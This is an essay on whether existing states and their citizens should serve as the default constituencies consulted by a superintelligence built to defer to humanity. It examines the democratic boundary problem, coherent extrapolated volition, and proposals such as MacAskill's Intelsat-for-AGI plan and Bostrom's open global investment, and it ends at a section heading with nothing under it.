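# Existing States and Their Citizenries as the Default Constituencies for a Superintelligence

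## Why a superintelligence that defers to humanity needs a list of constituencies

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect someone to build one have long asked what it should aim at. One family of answers, called *deference*, is that the system should act on what humanity collectively chooses, or at least stay within those choices. Its builders would then not build their own idea of a good world into it. Humanity as a whole would decide questions such as whether to settle other planets, how to share an economy many times larger than today's, and whether people should go on dying of old age.

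Humanity is some eight billion people with no common assembly and no agreed way of reaching a decision, so a superintelligence told only to "do what humanity chooses" can't yet act on that instruction. Somebody must first settle who gets asked, in what groups, with what weight and through whom. The groups are *constituencies*, sets of people whose input someone gathers and passes on together. The existing states and their citizens already form a list of constituencies that covers nearly the whole inhabited earth, even though many of the borders are the result of accident and force. The *state default* is the view that this list should be used unless people agree on something better.

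### What the builders must fix in advance

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three choices that designers cannot avoid when building an AI to follow the aggregate views of society. They must decide whose views to include (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them into a single view that the AI can act on (*aggregation*).

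Any of these can change the outcome by a lot. By Baum's figure, about a quarter of living humans are under 15, so an ordinary voting age of 18 excludes more than a quarter of the species. Measurement is hard because people do not have one consistent set of views. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Some of that spread comes from the different goods studied (money in some studies, health in others), but Baum attributes much of it to method. A superintelligence deferring to humanity on, say, how fast to use up a scarce mineral could get opposite instructions from the same people, depending on how it measured their views.

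Combining people's preferences is difficult even when everyone's preferences are known. Suppose Xavier ranks three options A, B, C, Yasmin ranks them B, C, A, and Zoe ranks them C, A, B. Then a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so majority preference doesn't select an option. The result can also depend on how voters are grouped, which is the problem that matters most for states. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, Al Gore and Hillary Clinton won more individual votes than their opponents and still lost, because the electoral college counts votes largely state by state.

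Baum argues that designers cannot avoid choosing constituencies by leaving the choice to the superintelligence, because any process for working out who should count already counts some people. He gives the example of the first enfranchisement of women in the United States and other countries, where the people voting on it were men. Designers could make the first list provisional and let the people on it admit others later. That would help, but anyone missing from the first list would still depend on the goodwill of those on it.

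### The boundary problem

Democratic theorists have met the same difficulty outside the context of AI. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the question of who legitimately makes up "the people". In 1983, Frederick Whelan gave this question its usual name, the *boundary problem*. It concerns who belongs to the *demos*, the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision. Whelan claimed that this is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically", and *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) quotes that claim in order to dispute it. A group has to exist before it can vote on anything, including who belongs to it.

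A small example shows why more voting does not help. Two villages lie on a river, Upstream with 600 adults and Downstream with 400. Someone proposes a dam, and before anyone votes on it, the villages have to settle whether Downstream gets a vote. In Upstream, 450 people want to keep the decision to themselves and 150 would let Downstream vote. All 400 people in Downstream want a vote.

- If only Upstream votes on the matter, Downstream stays out, by 450 to 150.
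- If both villages vote on it, Downstream comes in, by 550 to 450.

So the villagers need an earlier vote to decide who can vote on the electorate. If nobody changes their mind, Upstream voting alone will choose Upstream again, and the two villages voting together will choose both again. Adding more rounds doesn't change this. Each electorate chooses itself, so the final electorate is whichever one somebody picked at the start.

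Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* uses Northern Ireland as an example of a real dispute over who should vote. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the British government decided on behalf of the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded those boundaries as a kind of gerrymandering, since the border itself was in dispute. Both could be sincere democrats who wanted a referendum to settle the matter but disagreed about who should vote in it.

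Theorists disagree about how much follows from the regress. Dahl and Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle its own boundaries. Arrhenius thinks this conflates democracy as a method for making decisions with democracy as an ideal, for instance an ideal of fairly distributed power. On his view, even though we cannot use the method to decide who gets to use it, we can use the ideal to judge whether a given electorate is the right one. *Who Should Decide?*, a 2024 chapter, treats democracy as one set of institutions among several, worth having where it serves values such as equality, peace and security, and holds that no single principle fixes who should have a say in every kind of decision.

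These replies seem right, since an endless chain of votes does not prove that all electorates are equally good. But they replace the vote with an argument, and people disagree about the argument too. The designers of a deferring superintelligence would still have to stop at some point and specify a list of constituencies.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes two attitudes among people who have given up on a principled answer to that problem. Conservatives keep the existing units because redrawing them would only replace one arbitrary boundary with another. The same reasoning supports using existing states as the default. Radicals treat every boundary as permanently open to challenge, especially by people outside it. Miller finds neither attitude satisfactory. Redrawn boundaries have sometimes made democracy work better, so there is no reason to freeze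 the present ones, but a demos that is always open to renegotiation may be too unstable to make coherent decisions.

### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller's own complaint is that most writers have worked on only one part of the problem. He separates three things that one has to fix for any decision-making body, and a city council will do to illustrate them:

- *domain*, the places and people that the decisions apply to (the council's decisions apply inside Oxford);
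- *constituency*, the people entitled to take part (the people of Oxford, whom the council represents);
- *scope*, the matters that the body may decide (rubbish collection, but not health services).

Miller uses "constituency" to mean the whole demos. Here it means a group that answers together, and a worldwide scheme would have one demos containing many such groups.

Ideally, constituency, domain and scope fit together, so that a body of people decides matters that are properly theirs for an area that only they inhabit. Where the three do not fit, any of them can be adjusted. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The voters choose a site by the Mexican border, and the wind carries the fallout into Mexico. If the demos is the population of the existing state, nothing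 is wrong with this vote. Miller's scheme allows three repairs. Mexicans could get a vote, which enlarges the constituency. The United States could limit itself to tests whose fallout stays within its borders, which narrows the domain. Or the two countries could take atmospheric testing off the national agenda, which reduces the scope.

For much of a state's ordinary business, its constituency roughly matches its domain. Under the state default, a citizenry that exists because it governs one territory would help decide matters whose domain is the whole planet. Citizenries' origins don't make them an obviously sensible way to divide the planet for that purpose. They may still be the best division available, but that needs a separate argument.

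### States, citizens and residents

The usual legal definition of a *state*, from the Montevideo Convention, a 1930s treaty, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A *citizen* is someone whom a state counts as a full member under its own law, wherever that person lives. A *resident* is someone who lives on the state's territory, whatever their citizenship.

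A state's citizens and its residents overlap heavily but are not the same group, and neither is the same as the electorate. Robert Goodin gives examples in a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). Children and visiting foreigners are inside the borders but cannot vote. Foreigners who have settled permanently cannot vote either, except sometimes in local elections, while citizens living abroad mostly can. Goodin treats these as exceptions to a rule that is still basically geographical. They are a bigger problem for a scheme meant to cover all of humanity, because the *roll*, the list of people who count as members of a constituency, differs depending on whether it is based on citizenship or residence. Song notes that, for critics who think people subject to a state's coercive power should have a vote, citizenship rolls wrongly include expatriates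 whom the state hardly affects and wrongly omit foreign residents who live under its laws every day.

### Four designs

Someone who starts from existing states still has several quite different schemes to choose from. Four of them cover most of the ground.

- *Government vote*: each state's government gives the state's answer.
- *Citizenry vote*: each state's citizens vote, and the result counts as the state's answer.
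- *Person count*: states only supply the registers, and every person's answer counts equally in one world total.
- *Territorial self-rule*: the superintelligence follows each state's people on matters inside that state's territory.

Different lists of constituencies can lead to different decisions. In a hypothetical world with three states, the question is whether the superintelligence may extend the human lifespan without limit. The figures are invented, and each state has one vote wherever states vote.

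| State | Adult citizens | For | Against | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 million | 70 million | 30 million | Yes |
| Birch | 30 million | 12 million | 18 million | Yes |
| Cedar | 20 million | 9 million | 11 million | No |
| World | 150 million | 91 million | 59 million | |

The government vote is yes, two states to one. The citizenry vote is no, also two to one, because majorities in Birch and Cedar are against. The person count is yes, by 91 million to 59 million. Territorial self-rule gives no single answer for the world, because people in Alder may live indefinitely and people in Birch and Cedar may not.

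The government vote and the person count agree here only by coincidence. The government vote is yes because Birch's government voted against the wishes of 18 million of its 30 million citizens. If it had followed them, the result would have been no. The person count is yes because Alder is so big that its supporters alone outnumber all the opponents in the world. If Alder had several votes to reflect its size, the citizenry vote could also change to yes.

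Self-rule is probably the most accommodating of the four for some questions, but it still depends on who counts as a member of each people and which matters are internal. A citizen of Cedar who has lived in Alder for twenty years votes with Cedar in a citizenry vote. Under self-rule she lives by Alder's answer, and she has a say in it only if "Alder's people" means its residents rather than its citizens. Someone also has to decide whether lifespan is an internal matter. If people in Alder stop dying and its population keeps growing, its neighbours may well say that it isn't, and Alder can't settle the scope of self-rule on its own.

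In Baum's terms, all four designs take standing from states. Even the person count does so, because like the others it leaves out anyone whom no state has registered. The government vote differs from the citizenry vote in measurement, because officials rather than citizens report what the country wants. The citizenry vote and the person count can use the same ballots and differ only in aggregation. Territorial self-rule changes the domain, so there are many answers, each applying in one place. Real procedures can also mix the designs, as the Northern Irish settlement did when it combined popular votes in two places with a government's answer for a third.

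### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known rival to these designs gives states no role. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, in 2004. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment, describes a superintelligence that does roughly what the humans now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Nearly everyone would presumably still want not to be killed by a runaway machine, so it prevents that. They might never agree on pizza toppings, so it leaves those alone. CEV need not follow the majority, since a few people with a strong extrapolated wish can outweigh many with a weak one.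 It counts every living human, including very young children and uncontacted tribes. On the lifespan question, it would rely on a prediction of what all of them, and their children, would want after hearing everything there is to hear, rather than add up the 91 million and the 59 million. The proposal is not meant for the first advanced system that anyone builds, because so much could go wrong in specifying it. Like any other scheme, it also involves Baum's three choices. It gives standing to living humans, measures their views by extrapolation, and aggregates those views by keeping whatever coheres. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views, and cites as an example the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. The choice of whom to count can also be challenged. A commenter on Arbital's page lists alternatives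 to equal weight for everyone alive, including weight by current influence and equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and does not think any of them is so obvious that people would stop arguing for the others.

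## Proposals that give states a vote over advanced AI

CEV has no role for governments, but people who draft voting rules for an advanced AI project usually give the votes to governments. Governments have money, armies and legal power over AI companies, so anyone who wants a feasible plan starts with what governments might accept. The drafters seldom argue that states are a good way to divide humanity.

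These plans cover who controls the project that builds the AI, but not how to ask humanity what it wants. They still matter for deference because whoever controls the project also writes the AI's instructions. If the instructions are to defer to humanity, the same people decide who counts as humanity and the procedure for voting.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans can do, and more cheaply. His project would build AGI first and superintelligence later. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium of governments that built the first global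 satellite communications network. Intelsat's member countries were shareholders, and their votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it (Bostrom, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025).

Nine countries would found the new project. Five are the members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essentials for making advanced computer chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, even though its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still invest later, under the name Chinese Taipei. China isn't a founder either, because he presumes the US wouldn't accept it, but the founders would invite it to become an ordinary member.

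Members would agree to stop training the most powerful models outside the project. Under the draft treaty that MacAskill appends, members would need the project's permission for any training run that uses more than 10^27 computing operations. Countries that accept this limit without joining would be "in good standing" and would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

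Votes follow equity, which MacAskill divides like this:

- The US gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15% between them.
- All countries in good standing share 10%, half of it in equal amounts per country and half in proportion to population.
- Non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may buy shares too, but only countries get votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, which countries are in good standing, whether to amend the treaty, and what constraints to place on the AI's "constitution", the document that sets out how it should behave. MacAskill's example is a constraint that stops the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. An instruction to defer to humanity would presumably belong in the same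 document, as would any list of constituencies.

Under the plan, governments would vote with very unequal weights. They would also control who gets a vote, because they would decide which countries are in good standing and could turn away a country that is willing to pay and follow the rules. A state's people would have no separate standing, so if their government kept training forbidden models, they would lose their share along with it, even if they opposed the policy.

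### What the shares imply

With 52% of the equity, the US could pass any ordinary decision even if every other holder objected. Major decisions require two-thirds, so none could pass without the US, because the other holders together have only 48%. The American majority is deliberate, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as letting other countries influence a fairly small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day.

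The additional founders' condition protects the eight smaller founders much better than their equity does. Together with the US, they hold 67% of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If they split their 15% evenly, each has a little under 2%, so the US would need all eight unless it could replace a dissenter with countries that had bought shares later. The founders' condition requires the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four could block a major decision, however little equity they had.

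That condition is missing from the draft treaty, where major decisions need only two-thirds of the vote share. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. But the omission could matter a great deal, because some of the equity carries no votes, namely the shares that companies hold and those the project hasn't sold yet.

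It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The plan ties votes to equity and explicitly denies them only to companies and individuals, which suggests that it does. On the other hand, the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership, on top of what non-members in good standing receive, which suggests that it doesn't. The American share of the votes depends on the answer:

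| Who votes | Points of equity with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, reserved equity, and countries that have bought all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% |
| The same, without the reserved equity | 90 | 57.8% |
| Founders and reserved equity only | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

In the last two rows the US has more than two-thirds, so under the draft treaty it could settle the AI's constitution alone. These rows describe the project on its first day, before any other country has bought shares, unless unsold shares count towards the total. The US keeps its two-thirds until other countries have bought more than 1 of the 23 points if the reserved equity carries votes, or more than 11 if it doesn't. The early period is the most worrying because the project would presumably want a constitution before it trained anything very powerful.

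MacAskill does propose technical safeguards that would give the founders some power regardless of the vote count. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the US. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the trained model, split it between the founders, and require two-thirds of them to agree to unlock it. These safeguards would achieve much of what the missing condition would, but the draft treaty doesn't include them either.

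MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and fewer than one person in ten lives in a founding country. He argues that the plan may still be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, since the likely alternative is one country deciding everything. By joining, the US would share its costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if it refused. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a bargain, but it also means that bargaining power determined the list of founders.

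### The case for a coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a more principled argument for leaving most countries out. It considers a scenario in which AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI gains an overwhelming lead and in effect becomes a world government. Forethought argues that a coalition of democratic countries, rather than a global democracy, should govern such a project. It holds its conclusions weakly and considers only the implications of this scenario.

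Its least controversial reason is feasibility. Global democracy would require the US to give up a lot of power, and pushing hard for it might lead the US to act alone. I find no good reply to this in the abstract, but it is a prediction about one government's behaviour. The other two reasons would apply even if every government were willing to accept global democracy.

Forethought wants moral diversity among the people in charge, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and the different sides can compromise. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say increases the number by eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Most beings whose interests matter would have no vote in either case, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born.

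The comparison with a dictator is right, and avoiding one probably matters more than anything else in the plan. But population size is a poor measure of the diversity of people's views. By this measure, the roughly 760 million people in the nine founding countries are far more diverse than 10,000 people drawn at random from the whole world, even though the random group would include Nigerian Pentecostals, Indonesian Muslims and Indian Hindus in about their true proportions. No founding country is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Many people with roots in those places live in the founding countries, but they are minorities there, and each government casts its votes as a block. Nine countries may be enough if the aim is only to involve some thoughtful people, but for a compromise between humanity's moral views, it's a serious problem that none of the voting governments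 has to answer to most of the people who hold those views.

Forethought's most controversial reason is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of having their own country run by a strong leader or the military. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, only 31% did.

The figures appear to come from a survey described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), where 31% is the median for all 24 countries. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Forethought doesn't explain its 64%, but weighting each country by population could produce a similar figure, since India has about two-fifths of the people in the countries surveyed. In that case, removing India would lower the figure to about 49%. A population-weighted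 figure is relevant if every person in the world gets an equal vote, but if every country gets one vote, the median is a better guide and most of the contrast with the coalition disappears.

The survey is also weak evidence about how people would want to run the world. Pew asked about respondents' own countries, and counted anyone who approved of either military rule or a strong leader free of parliament and courts. When it asked an open question about how to improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. China wasn't among the 24 countries, so the survey doesn't measure the views of about 1.4 billion of the people the coalition would leave out. If the coalition were meant to select publics that dislike strongmen, Sweden should be the first member. But Sweden isn't among the eight likely members listed in *Thoughts on AGI and world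 government*, a version of the same note with footnotes. The United Kingdom is, although 47% of people there with below-median incomes supported one of the authoritarian options.

Another footnote there gives a simple model of why several governments are safer than one. In it, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and *n* leaders would have to conspire to do it. If their inclinations are independent, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four. The independence assumption is doubtful, because the same political mood can bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once. The larger problem is that *n* depends on the voting rule, since a coalition protects against a bad leader only where that leader needs the others' votes. For ordinary decisions in MacAskill's plan, *n* is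 1, because the US has a majority. For major decisions, it is at least 6 if the founders' condition applies (more if those six hold less than two-thirds of the votes), and possibly 1 if it doesn't.

### Five years to renegotiate

Both Forethought notes treat the arrangement as temporary, because designing a good world government is very hard and people should be able to do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. MacAskill's draft treaty therefore requires definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The excluded countries could hope for a better deal later, as happened with the original Intelsat, which the US dominated at first but in which other countries gradually gained power.

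The precedent is only partly encouraging. Countries that disliked Intelsat could launch their own satellites, and Bostrom mentions that the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival network called Intersputnik. The AGI project is supposed to have no rivals. If Forethought is right that it could become a world government, outsiders would have the least to bargain with five years after AGI. The draft makes treaty amendments a major decision, which the US can block, and it has no rule for what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. The AI advising the negotiators would also operate under a constitution that the interim members wrote. A fixed date is much better than none, but the excluded countries would need a guaranteed part in the later talks, which the draft doesn't give them.

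### Shareholders in place of citizens

Bostrom's own proposal, *open global investment*, gives states a smaller role. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people all over the world could buy shares in them. His main example is a single US-based company in which foreign governments and their citizens could also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. He thinks existing property law is likely to be more durable than a new institution, and that powerful people who own shares will have a reason to defend that law.

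Bostrom admits that poor people would have very little influence under this scheme. In reply, he compares it with the alternative of an American government project, using Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient for ownership of the world's stocks is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For an American government project, it would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of humanity would have none. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them.

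This is a good argument against a purely American project, but it doesn't work against a coalition. By the same method, giving everyone in MacAskill's nine founding countries an equal stake and everyone else nothing would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.91, which is within Bostrom's range for stocks. The Gini figures for stocks also measure wealth rather than control, which could be far more concentrated than ownership if Bostrom's company had several classes of shares. In his illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000.

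Bostrom's share scheme is built on private property, but it also relies on states to decide who gets the stronger votes and to make the rules. He suggests that anyone in the world might buy class A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the other classes. Someone whose government refused to sign would get a tenth of the votes per share that a class B holder gets, however responsible she was herself. The host government could still regulate the company, and could stop it from releasing a product or developing a more advanced model.

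Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, and expects that people may have to rethink governance after that. It would be hard to defend as a permanent way of finding out what humanity wants, since it gives a say in proportion to wealth. Bostrom also concedes that some countries may see an official collaboration between governments as more legitimate than a foreign corporation.

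### Middle powers, chip rules and the United Nations

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing resources that can't keep up with the US and China on their own. It estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that a partnership could still compete, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. It leaves the details of governance to the founding members. The partnership aims to protect its members' sovereignty, so states are the natural participants, and no member is supposed to represent humanity as a whole.

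Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, go further and describe AI chips that would give states direct technical control. The chips would enforce agreed rules, for instance by blocking the training of a very large model that hasn't passed safety checks. They would accept new rules only if every "approver" signed them cryptographically. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and smaller states might share one signature as a bloc. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, but a majority of approvers could extend it, so that one state couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

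Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing unanimity with a supermajority, and explain why major states would resist it. If 67 votes out of 100 can change the rules, a state with fewer than 34 has to worry that the others will combine against it, perhaps by slowing down the type of chip it uses most. Each major state would therefore try to negotiate enough votes to block changes alone. No more than two states can have 34 votes, so the talks would tend to return to a veto for each great power. Vetoes protect the great powers from abuse by each other, but they also let the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

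A project under the United Nations would include many more states. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, call for a UN-centred system for AI safety, with more equal access to AI and better representation of countries at different levels of development. Their framework covers governing AI and does not include a UN project to build it. MacAskill compares his plan with a UN-led project, which he considers more legitimate and more likely to include China. He prefers his own because it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, and is less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom adds that international organisations are often slow, and that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets.

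Those problems are serious for building an AI but much less serious for voting on what it should do, because a vote doesn't require a secret laboratory. A small coalition could build the system and still give every country a say in its constitution, but the coalition would have to agree to this in advance, and other countries would have to trust it to keep its word. Even if every country were included, each government, elected or not, would still speak for its whole population.

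### How states represent their publics on AI today

Most countries are absent from current AI diplomacy. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none, which left their people unrepresented in these initiatives. Some of the initiatives came from clubs such as the G7, so an absent country had not necessarily declined an invitation.

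The UN General Assembly gives every member state a seat, but its members were far apart on AI during its opening week in September 2026. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Trump's position is especially awkward for MacAskill's plan, which gives the US 52% of the votes to get it to join. MacAskill expects the plan to become realistic only after a sudden change in political sentiment, so one speech doesn't refute it. But if the US stays out anyway, the other countries have no reason to accept such lopsided terms.

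Companies also take part in this diplomacy. In the same week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. On 9 November, company executives signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside national leaders. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı lists the first signatories as the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations (*Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). The text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak.

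Only two of the six countries, Canada and the Netherlands, are among MacAskill's nine founders. The six have about 140 million people in total, less than 2% of humanity. More companies than countries have signed the declaration so far, though it remains open to new signatories.

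## The case for using borders as they stand

The governments in these talks take the existing list of states as given. There are practical arguments for doing the same when choosing whom a superintelligence should consult, and these arguments don't depend on the borders being fair.

### Every line is arbitrary

Burkina Faso shows how much a country's borders can depend on accident. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986) includes a short history of the country. In 1919 a French decree made six districts of a larger colony into a new colony, Upper Volta. In 1932 another decree abolished Upper Volta and divided its districts among the neighbouring colonies. A French law restored it in 1947 with its old boundaries. It became independent in 1960 and was renamed Burkina Faso in 1984. If France had left West Africa in 1940,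 Upper Volta would not have existed to become independent, and its people would probably now be citizens of Mali, Niger and Ivory Coast. In a world vote with one vote per state, Burkina Faso would have a vote because of the 1947 law.

The conservatives whom Miller describes would keep such borders because any new ones would be just as arbitrary. Miller disagrees. He has in mind cases where the old boundary enclosed populations that found it hard to make decisions together as one people, and a new boundary, either inside a federation or between two countries, allowed well-functioning democracies to develop. In 1905, for example, Norwegian voters approved leaving the union with Sweden by 368,208 to 184, and the two countries have got on well since. French-speaking Jura left the mostly German-speaking canton of Bern in 1979 and became a Swiss canton itself. Borders with accidental origins aren't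 all equally good, because we can still compare how well people live together inside each one. Miller thinks this comparison often favours existing states anyway, for reasons to do with political equality.

Conservatives can reply that Norway changed only one line, and almost everyone on the Norwegian side wanted the change. The designers of a superintelligence would have to redraw many lines at once, perhaps in a few months, for a vote whose result they could partly predict. Anyone who expected to lose under one map would push for another, and they would have more at stake than the French legislators of 1947 did, because the vote could decide whether people go on dying of old age.

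Nobody drew existing borders to rig this vote, which is a better reason to keep them than their arbitrariness. But they may still favour some peoples over others. Many borders follow the results of wars, so the list of states favours peoples whose ancestors had strong armies or allies. The Kurds, who number roughly 30 million or more, have no state.

### States as a focal point

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't communicate with that person. The typical answer, according to the American Economic Association, was under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Thousands of other places would do just as well, but Grand Central works because each person expects the other to think of it. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this kind of answer a *focal point*, a solution that stands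 out as the natural one even when people can't arrange it beforehand.

Focal points matter even when governments can talk to each other. Schelling told Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that open negotiations need something to bring people to a common expectation of the outcome. Without it, each side can keep asking for a slightly better deal. The existing list of states could serve this purpose in talks about constituencies because every government already knows it.

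An online essay, *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, objects to using the New York puzzle as the standard example because it doesn't matter where people meet in the puzzle, while in most real cases the choice matters. Suppose one bloc of governments represents a few very populous countries and another represents many small ones. They can agree to give each state one vote or to count people instead. The table gives invented scores for how much each bloc likes each result.

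| Result | Populous bloc | Small-state bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept one vote per state | 5 | 9 |
| Both accept a person count | 9 | 5 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each bloc would rather accept its less favoured rule than have no agreement, so either rule could win, depending on which one each bloc expects the other to insist on. A focal point can settle those expectations, but it can only help people choose among deals that all of them prefer to walking away. Suppose the populous bloc could build a superintelligence by itself and that this is worth 6 to it. It would then refuse one vote per state, which is worth only 5 to it, however obvious that rule seemed to everyone.

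Different people also find different choices obvious. *The Prototypical Negotiation Game* gives the Empire State Building as the most popular meeting place in New York. Schelling had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, and most of them chose that station. Diplomats would naturally think of states first because they deal with them throughout their careers, while many people who write about superintelligence think of individuals first.

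### Everyone now alive

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wants a starting point that gives nobody a motive to fight over it. He imagines taking advice from people after deleting their own names from it. Dennis, an imaginary man who thinks he should own the world, then can't recommend himself, and nobody else would recommend him. Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are sensible enough to worry about their own mistakes, and asks what they would advise him to do if he were building it instead. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but they know he would never agree, so they would tell him to include the whole world, and he would give them the same advice.

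This is a good argument for including everyone, but it doesn't show that people should answer as individuals. Two hostile governments could reason the same way and agree to include all states. The rule "one vote per state" also passes the test of deleting names, although every government knows whether it would benefit from the rule.

Arbital gives further reasons for limiting the group to living humans. The physicist Leo Szilard is dead and can't object to being left out, and if most living people would want on reflection to include him, the system can do so later. The same goes for animals. Very young children and uncontacted tribes can't help or obstruct the project either, but Arbital includes them. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, and they will have to live in the future the system creates. Their relatives might also be offended, and leaving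 them out would make the boundary less simple.

States cover powerless people less well than CEV does. An uncontacted tribe in the Amazon lives inside a state's borders, but officials can't register its members or give them ballots. Children count toward a country's population but can't vote. Much of this difference comes from the method rather than from the use of states. CEV can include a baby because it relies on prediction, whereas any scheme that relies on voting has trouble including one.

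Arbital's reasons aren't entirely consistent. It excludes animals partly because they don't sponsor the project and can't get angry at people who take over the world. Uncontacted tribes don't sponsor the project either, and they don't know it exists. So the tribes are included mainly because leaving them out would be unkind and would complicate the boundary. Those are decent reasons, but they don't explain why rival parties would agree on this boundary.

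The commenter on Arbital's page who doubts that any weighting is a strong focal point makes a related objection. If the purpose is cooperation, the natural default would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal weight would drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it is an odd way to avoid conflict. The commenter then imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying to be fair. People could reasonably object both to dividing all resources equally and to leaving them where they are. The commenter thinks shares would still matter even if AI made everyone very rich. They wouldn't matter to people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes will still compete for resources.

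If this objection is right, "everyone now alive" is a weaker alternative to states than Yudkowsky hoped. But the objection does little to strengthen the case for states. A rule that gives parties enough influence to keep them from breaking away would favour the United States, China and a few companies, and would give almost nothing to Tuvalu. MacAskill's plan, which gives the United States 52%, is close to what such a rule would produce. States are probably still the most obvious choice for who should take part, at least among governments, but that doesn't settle how much each should count.

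### Settled borders and peace
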